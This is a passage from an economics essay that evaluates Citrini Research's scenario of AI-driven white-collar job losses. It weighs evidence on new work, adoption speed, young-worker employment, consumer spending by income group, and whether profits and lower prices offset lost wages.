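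Reinstatement has been very large over long periods. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate by the economist David Autor and colleagues that roughly 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. This figure, often used to reassure people who worry about automation, covers 78 years, and the figures for shorter periods are much smaller. Job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of work in 1990. Titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent in 2000, and those added between 2000 and 2018 accounted for 9.9 percent in 2018.

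New kinds of work have therefore absorbed between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the workforce a year. In the scenario, unemployment rises by about two and a half percentage points a year. Newly invented jobs could not make up for losses at that speed, so most laid-off office workers would have to move into existing kinds of work, such as nursing or teaching.

New work also tends to appear in new companies, so looking only at older firms can make it seem that a technology is destroying jobs overall. Esposito and Zhang found that between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, newly founded firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year while existing firms lost nearly a million on net. By 1998, firms founded since 1978 employed 42 percent of payroll workers.

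### Why the note expects this time to be different

Citrini Research acknowledges this history, mentioning that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers rose for twenty years. But it argues that each of those new jobs needed a person, whereas AI "improves at the very tasks humans would redeploy to". A programmer who loses a job to AI can't move into managing AI if AI does that as well.

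In the example with 100 tasks, if AI can do nine out of every ten new tasks, the economy needs 100 new tasks, rather than ten, to replace the human work it has lost. This is the note's best argument, and the history of the last two centuries is a poor reply because the argument is about what has changed since then. But the argument only works if AI takes up new tasks almost as soon as they appear. Citrini Research simply asserts this when it writes that AI made dozens of roles obsolete for each one it created.

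*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for the same openings as people. When AI costs 70 percent of a human wage, firms expand from 250 positions to 312, because lower costs bring in more business. But about 12 fewer people have jobs, and unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points. AI ends up with about a third of all employment. 94 percent of dismissed workers find work again at some point, but they compete with AI systems that apply several times as often. The parameters are assumptions, so the result is not a forecast, but it shows that firms can grow without employing more people.

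People who expect jobs to survive often argue that demand will rise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in May 2026. If AI does 90 percent of a job, Amodei said, people will do the remaining 10 percent and become ten times as productive. Employment then holds up only if customers want ten times as much of the product. That is conceivable for software but hard to imagine for insurance claims, since cheaper processing doesn't cause more of the losses that people claim for.

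Citadel Securities argued more broadly that people find new things to want. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour working week by the early twenty-first century. Productivity grew as he predicted, but people chose to consume much more instead of working much less. That is a good reason to expect demand for something other than insurance claims, but it doesn't answer Citrini's note because it doesn't show who will do the work to meet that demand.

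A more direct reply is that some work needs a person. Citadel Securities lists physical, relational, regulatory and supervisory tasks, and adds that companies worry about trust and legal liability. Citrini Research dismisses much of this as "friction with a friendly face", which may be a fair description of what estate agents do, but not of what surgeons or judges do. It is less clear whether there is enough such work for everyone who might need it, or whether it pays as well as the jobs people lose.

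The remaining reply is that companies adopt technology slowly. Citadel Securities argued that adoption follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the remaining users have less to gain. It also expected the cost of computing power to protect some jobs. AI adoption will surely level off eventually, but the shape of the curve doesn't determine when, or how many jobs will have gone by then.

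### How much depends on speed

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses a model in which AI eventually takes a fixed number of jobs and only the pace varies. Displaced workers must retrain, and in the main version the retraining system can handle at most 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. In the slow case, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level. In the fast case, it takes 4.4 years, and at the peak nearly 9 percent of the workforce loses work each year, so queues for retraining form. As the wait gets longer, more people give up and retire or go onto disability benefits. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 percent to 26 percent.

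Each layoff also lengthens the queue for everyone else, and the employer has no reason to take that into account. In the model, a fast transition is worth it only if AI raises the productivity of labour by at least 7.2 percent. The AI in the note seems powerful enough to do that, so fast adoption could benefit the country as a whole while being terrible for a quarter of the workers it displaces.

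In Esposito and Zhang's own model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once. The same increase spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a percent, and the loss disappears after about seven years. The outcome in both models therefore depends heavily on whether disruption takes about three years, as in the memo, or the five to fifteen years that van Geelen himself considered more realistic.

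A slower path could still bring severe job losses. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, uses a model calibrated to American data in which employment falls 23 percent, half of that within five years, while productivity triples. That loss is as severe as anything in the note, though somewhat slower. In another possible outcome of the same model, AI improves without limit and employment rises, so the result depends heavily on which path the economy takes.

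Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, most of those occupations still had healthy employment growth.

### What had happened to jobs by 2026

When Citadel Securities replied to the note in February 2026, postings for software engineers on the job site Indeed were 11 percent higher than a year before. If AI were about to replace office workers, one would expect to see it first in software. Citadel Securities also found that the share of people who used AI for work every day was "unexpectedly stable" in a regular survey of AI use.

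Both figures are weaker than they look. Daily use is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because it counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a day the same as someone who runs twenty agents. The OpenRouter figures suggest that the amount of work per user was changing much faster than the number of users.

A job posting only shows that a company says it wants to hire. The blogger Haldar, in *A Tale of Two Job Markets*, compared a later Citadel Securities chart of rising postings with data on falling employment among junior programmers, and pointed out that both can be right. Employment results from past hiring, while postings are about future hiring. Employers may also be posting more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill, since AI makes it easy to write an advertisement.

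Payroll records provide better evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, a company that processes pay for other firms, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. They concluded that there was no widespread displacement.

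Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, came to the same view in July 2026. As Lichtenberg reported, McCrory found that unemployment had not risen among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, relative to other workers. He also noted that every occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue included tasks that Claude didn't handle. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. His view differs from that of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had warned in May 2025 of unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, a range that includes the note's 10.2 percent.

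If companies cut back by not hiring beginners, McCrory's comparison of unemployment by occupation would mostly miss it. Government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or analyst.

### The gap for young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent below in July 2025. Roughly half of the current gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure does not mean that AI has eliminated 19 percent of junior positions. The gap comes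 mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research points out that AI models could do very little that year. It also mentions pandemic over-hiring and remote work as possible causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

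*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) also gives reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Young workers in exposed jobs were back to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was not just a correction. The losses are in occupations where people mostly have AI do their tasks rather than help with them, a pattern that high interest rates wouldn't obviously produce.

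Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Using government records, Tucker found a 12.4 percent decline for workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed at most a quarter of it to monetary policy. In Denmark, however, the decline among young workers was no worse at workplaces that encouraged AI use. Similar declines also occurred around the American recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, which had nothing to do with language models. But the United States was not in a recession in 2026, so the resemblance is a little puzzling. AI probably explains part of the gap, and more of its widening since 2025 than of its beginning.

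Two studies of companies make a role for AI more plausible. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) covers 5,414 multinational firms that together employ 38 percent of American programmers. Companies that adopt AI early differ from others in many ways, so the economists used the timing of software contract reviews, which firms schedule in advance. Some firms happened to have a review coming up when GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, became available. A year after adopting Copilot because of this timing, firms were hiring 29 percent fewer technical workers each quarter, mostly because they hired fewer junior programmers. They did not lay off more people, and their total technical staff did not measurably shrink.

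These results are consistent if hiring is small relative to the existing staff. If a firm usually hires 3 percent of its technical workforce each quarter, cutting that hiring by 29 percent would leave the workforce less than 1 percent smaller at the end of the quarter than it would otherwise have been. A company that shrinks only by hiring less also can't shrink faster than people leave, which is much slower than the rounds of layoffs in the note.

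Borri and colleagues found something similar for agents. For each of 1,784 listed companies, they measured how much the share price tended to rise, relative to the market, in weeks when agent use grew quickly. They used this as a measure of exposure to agents and compared it with the company's later job postings. In the six months after Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code in September 2025, growth in postings was 4.7 percent lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure. There was no significant effect on postings for senior jobs, and advertised pay did not fall.

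The measure is indirect, because a company's shares can rise along with agent use for reasons unrelated to how many people it needs. The largest effect was in health care, which is strange because few people would name it as the industry most open to replacement by software agents. Since the method compares companies with one another, it also can't show whether postings fell nationwide.

So far, the people losing out are mostly beginners who were never hired. The note's typical victim is a product manager earning $180,000 who loses her job in a third round of layoffs. The difference matters for the spiral because beginners who never had a large salary have no spending from it to cut.

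### What "no clear decline" can rule out

Most studies that compare jobs exposed to generative AI with other jobs have found no clear decline in employment. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large a decline those studies could have missed.

A study based on a sample of workers estimates the change in jobs as a range. If that range runs from a 3 percent loss to a 2 percent gain, researchers will report no clear decline because it includes zero, even though the results are also consistent with a 3 percent loss. Whether 3 percent is a large loss depends on how many jobs AI could plausibly have eliminated by now.

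Meng and Chen based their benchmark on surveys of working Americans aged 18 to 64. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, these workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI, and they said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of those working hours. Each hour spent with AI therefore saved about 0.36 of an hour. If employers had used all the saved time to cut staff, employment would have fallen by about 0.36 percent for every 1 percent of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen call this "full conversion".

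They then redid a comparison by Yale's Budget Lab, a research centre, using the government's monthly household survey, and expressed the result in the same units. The largest loss that fits the data is 0.39. Since this is above 0.36, the comparison cannot rule out either that employers have already turned every saved hour into lost jobs or that AI has eliminated no jobs.

| Comparison | Largest loss that fits the data | Loss if all saved time became job cuts |
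|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, redone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Budget Lab, without the 2015–2019 trend | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Chandar, redone | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The exact numbers matter less than how close they are. If the first had been 0.35, the data would technically have ruled out full conversion, but not a loss almost as large. Meng and Chen also examined 686 occupations in official employment statistics, where the margin of error would have to shrink by more than half to rule out full conversion. In the kind of unemployment comparison that McCrory relies on, they found that the gap between exposed and other workers rose by 0.2 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 0.15 points to a rise of 0.58. They consider this even weaker evidence.

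This weakens the use of such studies as proof that AI is harmless, but it gives the note little support. Since people spent about 4 to 6 percent of their working time with AI, a response of 0.39 would mean a loss of roughly 1.6 to 2.5 percent of jobs. In a country with about 160 million workers, that is a few million jobs, which is serious but well short of the losses in the scenario. On the same assumptions, the data rule out much larger losses up to mid-2026. The studies found little effect partly because AI still took up little of the working day.

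Meng and Chen make fairly strong assumptions. They suppose that employers in every occupation respond to AI in the same way, that AI use is proportional to their measure of exposure, and that nothing else affected exposed jobs differently. If displaced workers move from exposed jobs to less exposed ones, comparing the two groups exaggerates the loss, because one shrinks while the other grows. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they made some of their choices after seeing the results.

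Job losses could also be higher than full conversion implies. The surveys record how long people say they use AI, so they probably miss much of what agents do unattended overnight. That may not have mattered much in 2024, but it matters more now that agents account for most of the traffic on a service like OpenRouter.

New firms are also hard to see. Esposito and Zhang found that, up to the first quarter of 2026, exposure to language models was not linked to job losses at existing workplaces or job creation at new ones. Their model predicts this for a technology that spreads gradually, but they admit that they would see the same result if the technology had no effect. Other studies they cite found 10 to 20 percent more new businesses forming in industries where AI can help with founding a company. Many of those businesses have no employees yet, and payroll statistics will record any jobs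 they create with a delay. Official numbers could therefore overstate displacement for a few years.

### The scenario's figures for October 2026

In Citrini Research's scenario, the labour market of October 2026 has fewer than 5.5 million job openings and about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening. These figures imply more than 9 million unemployed, or about 5.5 percent of a labour force of some 170 million. That is hard to reconcile with the note's remark that the unemployment rate "did not blow out". The rate was 4.28 percent when Citadel Securities wrote its reply, and a rise of more than a point within a year has normally meant a recession, which does not begin until 2027 in the scenario.

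| | Scenario, October 2026 | Official figures earlier in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings | Below 5.5 million | 7.6 million (April) |
| Unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | About 1 (mid-2026) |
| Unemployment rate | About 5.5 percent (implied) | 4.2 percent (June) |

The figure for openings comes from an Associated Press report of 2 June in Fortune's *Economic Data* section, and the other two come from McCrory's analysis. To match the scenario, openings would have had to fall by more than 2 million, or 28 percent, between April and October. The fall would have had to happen even sooner, because the government publishes these figures more than a month late, and a headline in October would normally be about August. The labour market was far from the scenario a few months before the autumn, but these figures don't show what happened after that.

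Layoffs and quits both fell in April. People tend to stay in their jobs when they doubt they will find something better, so this looks like a market in which workers are fairly secure but job seekers struggle to get hired. Postings for software jobs were still rising in the spring. In the note's scenario, Indeed reports a sharp fall in software, finance and consulting postings in November and December 2026.

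A low unemployment rate could hide displacement if people who lost their jobs stopped looking for new ones, as many do in Levy Yeyati's model. There was little sign of that by the middle of 2026. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who had a job was close to its highest level in decades. That share falls when people stop working, whether or not they look for another job.

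## From lost salaries to lower consumer spending

Citrini Research argues that white-collar layoffs would reduce consumer spending disproportionately, because people with high salaries buy a large share of the cars, holidays and restaurant meals. It accepts that in an ordinary recession low-paid workers cut back first, since they spend nearly everything they earn. Laid-off white-collar workers would use their savings to keep spending as before for two or three quarters, so the drop would show up late. Colleagues who still have jobs would start saving in case they are next, and those who lost their jobs would look for work in services, which would push down pay there too.

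Part of this holds even if high earners have a lower MPC. Suppose a worker who earns $50,000 and has an MPC of 0.9 loses all of that income. Spending falls by $45,000. The note's product manager goes from $180,000 at Salesforce to $45,000 as an Uber driver, and with an MPC of 0.5 she spends $67,500 less. If low-paid workers had lost the same $135,000 between them, they would have spent $121,500 less. A white-collar layoff therefore reduces spending by more than a low-paid worker's layoff, but by less per dollar of lost wages, so a given fall in the labour share is less dangerous when it comes from high salaries.

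### Whether 2 percent can become 3 or 4 percent

In the note, white-collar workers hold 50 percent of jobs and do roughly 75 percent of discretionary spending (spending on things people could go without). A 2 percent decline in their employment cuts discretionary spending by "something like" 3 to 4 percent. The note doesn't include the calculation behind this figure.

With 160 million workers in the country, 2 percent of the white-collar half is 1.6 million people. If they are typical of the group, they do 1.5 percent of all discretionary spending (2 percent of the group's 75 percent share). Even if they stopped all of it, the direct loss would be only that 1.5 percent. For the loss to reach 3 or 4 percent, the people who lose their jobs must have been unusually big spenders, or other people must cut back as well.

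| What happens after 2% of white-collar workers lose their jobs | Fall in discretionary spending |
|---|---|
| They spent the white-collar average and cut it by half | 0.75% |
| They spent the average and stop completely | 1.5% |
| They spent twice the average and stop completely | 3% |
| They spent the average and cut it by half, and other white-collar workers cut theirs by 3% | 3% |
| They spent twice the average and cut it by half, and other white-collar workers cut theirs by 3% | 3.7% |

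The claim could therefore be true, but on realistic assumptions most of the fall in discretionary spending comes from people who still have jobs. If discretionary purchases were 40 percent of consumer spending, a 3.5 percent fall in them would lower consumer spending by 1.4 percent and GDP by about 1 percent. That would hurt, but the slump in the scenario would require several such falls.

The 75 percent figure has no source in the note either, though it looks about right. According to Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, the bottom half of households by income did less than 30 percent of the spending in the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2024. The top half therefore did more than 70 percent, and probably an even larger share of discretionary spending. Many clerks earn little and many electricians earn a lot, but white-collar workers and the top half overlap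 enough to make the figure believable.

### The top 10 percent

The note's other figure is much weaker. In the note, the top 10 percent of earners account for more than 50 percent of all consumer spending, and the top 20 percent for about 65 percent. The 50 percent figure almost certainly comes from Mark Zandi, chief economist of the research firm Moody's Analytics. Fox Business' *America's wealthiest households driving nearly half of consumer spending* gave his estimate as 49.7 percent, up from about 36 percent three decades earlier. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported it as 49.2 percent for the second quarter of 2025. Moody's later changed its method to reflect taxes, and its estimate for all of 2025 is now 45.8 percent, according to a column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

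| Estimate | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The note | More than 50% | About 65% |
| Moody's, before the tax correction (second quarter of 2025) | 49.2% | – |
| Moody's, after it (2025) | 45.8% | 59% (third quarter) |
| Dallas Fed economists (average for the 2020s) | – | 56.5% |
| Experimental government series (2023) | 25.7% | – |
| Consumer Expenditure Survey (2024) | 22.9% | 38.3% (average for the 2020s) |

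The estimates differ so much because Moody's doesn't observe anyone's spending. It uses Federal Reserve data on wealth to estimate how much each income group saves, subtracts that from the group's disposable income, and counts the remainder as spending. Any error in income or saving carries over into the spending estimate. The economist Antoine Levy objected that the top 10 percent receive only 30 to 37 percent of income after taxes and transfers and save more than others, so their share of spending must be lower than that. The objection is strong but not quite conclusive, because people can also spend money from selling shares, and disposable income leaves out capital gains.

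The survey has the opposite problem. It captures less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts, as Horwich notes, and the richest households are the most reluctant to answer it. Zandi told the columnist that he trusts the trend in his figures more than their level. But the trend is also disputed. In the experimental government series, which combines the survey with the national accounts, the top tenth's share was slightly higher in 2000 than in 2023. The true share is probably around 30 percent, and there is little reason to think it is above 50.

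This matters less for the note than one might expect, because few of the people who lose their jobs need to be in the top tenth. That group starts at a household income of about $250,000, so the product manager belongs to it only if someone else in her home earns at least $70,000, which gives the household a second salary to live on. But suppose that all 1.6 million people who lose their jobs, 1 percent of the workforce, are from the top tenth, with one earner per household, and stop spending altogether. Total consumer spending then falls by 5 percent if the top tenth does half of it, and by 2.3 percent if the survey is right.

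### Salaries and share prices

Zandi's explanation for the high share also weakens the note's use of it. He attributes much of the growth in spending at the top to the wealth effect, the tendency of people to spend more when their assets gain value. Households in the top fifth by income own almost 90 percent of shares and mutual funds (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). Losing a salary reduces their spending less if that spending depends heavily on share prices.

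Wages seem to explain only part of the recent growth in spending. The New York Fed's *Explaining the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026) compares spending since 2023 with pay, prices and wealth. The lowest-paid workers had the fastest wage growth for parts of 2023 and 2024, yet high earners' spending still pulled ahead. The paper finds that inflation, which was higher for poor households, and wealth explain this better. The net worth of the top 1 percent by income had grown by more than 25 percent after inflation, and that of the middle 40 percent by less than 10 percent.

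In the scenario's first phase, share prices rise while layoffs spread, so their effects on consumption partly cancel out. If shareholders spend three cents of each extra dollar of wealth, a $5 trillion rise in share prices adds $150 billion a year to consumption. If the 1.6 million laid-off workers each spent $100,000 less, consumption would fall by $160 billion. The shareholders and laid-off workers are mostly in different households, but a restaurant earns the same revenue from a dollar spent by either group.

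A crash would reverse this, and the wealth effect would make the slump much worse. But in the memo, the recession has begun by the second quarter of 2027, before the crash in November. Lost salaries and fear therefore have to be the main causes of the recession's start.

### How people spend after losing a job

Citrini Research contrasts white-collar workers, who live on savings for a while, with factory workers who "stop spending next week". Bank records don't support such a sharp contrast. In *Consumer spending during unemployment*, Ganong and Noel (2017) followed nearly 200,000 accounts of people who received unemployment benefits. Their spending on nondurable goods and services fell by only 6 percent when they lost their jobs and then stayed roughly level. When the benefits ran out, it fell by a further 13 percent, to about 18 percent below where it started.

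Benefits typically last six months, so for these people, too, the larger cut came about two quarters after the layoff. They could see it coming, but most didn't prepare. The explanation that fits best, according to Microeconomic Insights' research summary *Consumer spending during unemployment*, is that many people live hand to mouth while unemployed.

The note calls the cut in spending rational, but a rational person who expected to earn a quarter of her old salary for good would cut back at once instead of running down her savings for nine months. A delay makes sense if people expect to find another job like their last one, or if they don't plan very carefully. Ganong and Noel's results make a lack of careful planning a plausible explanation.

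States cap unemployment benefits, so well-paid white-collar workers, such as a manager on $180,000, get back a much smaller share of their pay than the average recipient does. But they are also more likely to have money in the bank, which helps them keep spending. JPMorgan Chase's *Spending after Job Loss from the Great Recession through COVID-19* covers more than two million job losses. In its data, a household's liquid savings explain far more of the fall in spending than the state of the economy does, and households with little cash make the sharpest cuts.

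The note's claim that savings delay cuts in spending is well supported, while its claim that the eventual cuts are deeper is less so. Someone with savings who finds a decent job within a few months may never cut back very much. But Dickens, Sederberg and Triest (2018), in *How Do Households Cope with the Loss of Earnings Following Job Loss?*, found that most households are unlikely to avoid substantial cuts when someone is out of work for a very long time.

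### Lower pay in the next job

Lower pay can reduce spending for much longer than unemployment does. In a 1993 study, the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 25 percent less several years later.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) uses Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up such losses over 20 years, giving less weight to later years. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. This supports the idea of a spiral, since workers lose more from each layoff when unemployment is high.

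It also shows how extreme the note's example is. On a salary of $180,000, these losses come to about $250,000 and $500,000. If the product manager drove for Uber at $45,000 for 20 years, the same method would put her loss at about $1.7 million, or more than nine years of her old salary. That is over three times the average loss in a bad recession. Some people have suffered losses that large, but the note's argument depends on such losses being common.

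For that to happen, employers would have to stop hiring people for the kind of work they used to do. Something like this already happens in recessions. In *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, the economist Christopher Huckfeldt argues that losing a job costs workers more in a recession because employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards. Workers who can't meet them move down to less skilled jobs and bear most of the lasting losses. Employers relax their standards again in an ordinary recovery, but they might not if AI had taken over the work.

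The next step in the note is that these people drag down pay for everyone else in services. The direction of this effect is reasonable, but it would probably be small at first. If all 1.6 million moved into the other half of the labour market, the number of workers there would rise by 2 percent. Suppose this lowered pay by 1 percent, and existing workers cut their discretionary spending by 2 percent in response. They account for about a quarter of all discretionary spending, so the total would fall by half a percent. The effect could be much larger in an occupation that is easy to enter, such as driving for Uber, and it would grow if layoffs continued. Lower pay would also make rides and meals cheaper, which would offset some of the loss.

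### Fear among people who still have jobs

Precautionary saving, meaning saving in case of bad times, could reduce consumer spending more than all of this. In October 2026 Americans saved 4.1 percent of their disposable income, or about $1 trillion at an annual rate, according to the BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). If nervous households raised that to 6.1 percent, they would spend almost $500 billion a year less, about three times the $160 billion from 1.6 million laid-off workers.

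Leer and Bruun (2026), in *February 2026 Macro Update*, a report for the polling firm Morning Consult, found that sentiment among high-income consumers had fallen by 17.8 points, the steepest drop since the pandemic began. They attributed the drop to worries about jobs, since share prices were still near record highs.

But people don't always act on what they tell pollsters. The saving rate fell over the following months and was 3.8 percent in September, compared with about 5 percent a year earlier, according to Marketplace's *The economy grew 3.4% this summer* (2026). This doesn't contradict the note's timeline, in which professionals don't start saving more until February 2027. It does suggest that bad news about AI and jobs isn't enough to make people save more, and that they may have to see layoffs around them first.

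### Spending in late 2026

Consumer spending grew strongly for most of the year, rising at an annual rate of 3.8 percent after inflation in both the second and third quarters, according to TD Bank's *U.S. Consumer Spending Cools in September as Inflation Bites* (2026). The BEA then recorded almost no growth in September and none in October, even though disposable income rose by 0.5 percent after inflation that month.

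The note describes this combination of higher saving and a pause in spending, and if layoffs had begun in early 2026, a delay of two or three quarters would put the cut in spending at about this time. But one month of data is weak evidence. Prices were also 3.8 percent higher than a year before, partly because of expensive energy. *U.S. Consumers Press Pause After Strong Spending Last Quarter* (Bramwell, 2026) described households as taking a break from spending before the holidays.

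The figures by income group are more useful because the trouble in the scenario starts with high earners. Between January 2023 and March 2026, retail spending after inflation grew by 7.6 percent among households earning more than $125,000, about 3 percent among middle-income households, and just over 1 percent among those earning less than $40,000, according to New York Fed figures reported in Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026). The figures exclude cars and many of the services that rich people buy.

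By the summer the gap was closing, because poorer households were catching up. Bank of America Institute's *Consumer Checkpoint* (2026) reports that July card spending was up 5.4 percent from a year earlier among the bank's lower-income customers and 4.9 percent among its middle-income customers. Some of that increase was due to inflation. The top 5 percent of earners were still ahead of everyone else, and their spending was growing faster than their pay, which the bank attributed to rising share prices. Savings balances were still high in all income groups, so most households had not begun to use them up.

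High earners apparently kept spending into the autumn. American Express, whose customers are relatively affluent, reported that card spending rose 8 percent year on year in the third quarter and restaurant spending rose 9 percent, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). Lower-income households were under more strain. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Gen Z and millennials will make up half of holiday spending* that shoppers were switching to cheaper stores more than at any time since 2021. He also cited a Goldman Sachs economist who found that benefit cuts, slower wage growth and petrol prices had weighed most on these households in 2026.

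The note's one prediction about pay for this period is that real wages would fall for most of 2026 in both white-collar and blue-collar work. The evidence is mixed. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua in November that real wages were falling and that wages were "not driving consumption". But in July, after-tax pay in Bank of America Institute's lower-income group was 5.2 percent higher than a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with laid-off professionals crowding into service jobs. Where real pay did fall, rising energy prices are a simpler explanation than AI.

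## Whether profits, investment and lower prices replace the lost spending

When a company replaces an employee with AI, the employee's salary goes to the owners as profit, to customers through lower prices, or to the company that supplies the AI. The displacement spiral occurs only if the recipients spend less of the money than the employee did. Most economists who rejected the note disputed that they would spend less, though they disagreed about who would do the spending.

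### An old dispute

In 1803 the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued that production creates its own market, because everyone who sells something earns an income they can spend on something else. Under this principle, now called Say's law, a country can produce too much of one good, such as hats, but not too much of everything. Say's contemporary Thomas Malthus thought that the rich could save so much that goods in general would go unsold. John Maynard Keynes gave this objection its modern form in the 1930s, and the example of the $100 economy used his reasoning for the case where the interest rate stayed at 4 percent.

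Martin Ford argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that an economy built on mass markets must decline once machines do most of the work, because the people who depend on jobs "are the same individuals who buy the products produced". The economist Alex Imas quotes this passage in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay published about a month before Citrini's note, and tries to work out when it would be true.

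Imas starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend all their wages, while each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When someone invents nets that need no crew, the workers all move to the coconut groves and may be better off because fish is now cheap. When machines pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. The ten owners, now the only customers, buy 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

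The island's economy collapses because people have no work left and the owners want nothing more. In the note's scenario, however, nearly nine in ten people who want a job still have one at the worst point, and Citrini Research gives no reason why the owners would want nothing more.

### What owners do with their profits

Profits can be "reinvested, distributed, taxed, or spent", as Citadel Securities put it. In its rebuttal, the firm accepted that owners consume less of each extra dollar than workers do, but expected investment or redistribution to make up the difference.

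Dividends don't necessarily replace the lost spending, because shareholders may save them. A shareholder who uses a dividend to buy shares from another investor may push up share prices, but neither of them has bought any of the economy's output. Saving supports demand only if someone uses the money to build or buy something new, such as a data centre or a house. Citadel's reply therefore depends mostly on how much companies want to invest.

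Owners spend some of their gains. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) uses Federal Reserve figures to estimate how much. The wealthiest tenth of American households hold 87.4 percent of shares and mutual funds. Households in the top fifth by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and other households spend 7.5 cents. Assuming the wealthiest tenth spend at the same rate as the top fifth by income, the paper calculates that an extra dollar of share value from AI raises consumption by about 1.6 cents.

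A worker might spend 90 cents from a dollar of pay. Shareholders spend far less from a dollar of extra share value, but a dollar of extra annual profit can raise share value by many dollars. If shares sell for 20 times annual profits, it raises their value by $20, and the owners then spend about 33 cents more each year. This is well below what workers would have spent, but it is not negligible.

Bayraktar also compared the gains with the pay that workers lose. For each dollar of AI rents (roughly, the extra profits that automation brings its owners), Bayraktar assumes that exposed workers lose 2.5 cents of pay and that gains to other workers add half a cent of spending. With the 1.6 cents from shareholders, the gains total 2.14 cents, or 0.36 cents less than the lost pay. Even if AI rents reached 10 percent of GDP, the shortfall would be less than 0.04 percent of GDP.

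I would be wrong to read much into a number this small, and so would either side of the debate.

The figures for pay are assumptions, and the shortfall becomes a surplus if the loss is 1.5 cents instead of 2.5. The calculation also counts every cent of lost pay as lost spending. The shortfall disappears if exposed workers cut their spending by less than 86 cents for each dollar of pay they lose. In Bayraktar's wider model, prices adjust until everything sells, so the model cannot produce a slump caused by too few buyers.

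### Lower prices

Krugman thought the note overlooked the people who gain from AI. He agreed that the people it hurts will spend less, but argued that if AI makes companies much more productive, prices will fall and everyone else's income will buy more, so they will spend more. He couldn't think of a technology that had quickly destroyed an industry and also caused an economic crisis. Streaming, for example, wiped out video rental shops within a few years, and nobody blames it for a recession.

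Albrecht made a similar point in Economic Forces against the claim that the spiral has no natural brake. He wrote that prices are the brake, because when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. That is how the market for a single product works, but it assumes that buyers' incomes stay the same. If AI makes legal advice cheaper, people whose incomes haven't changed will buy more of it, but they may not if AI also lowers many of their incomes. Albrecht criticized Citrini Research for reasoning from single companies to the whole economy, but his own argument similarly reasons from a single market to the whole economy.

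Lower prices help more when companies pass on more of their savings. Suppose a company saves $100 by laying off a worker who used to spend $90 of it. If the company cuts its prices by the full $100, its customers, who are mostly workers themselves, can buy about $90 worth of other things, and sales across the economy hold up. If the owners instead keep the $100 and spend $20 of it, sales fall by $70. The full price cut can prevent a slump, but the worker stays unemployed unless total spending rises, because the economy now produces the same output with one fewer person.

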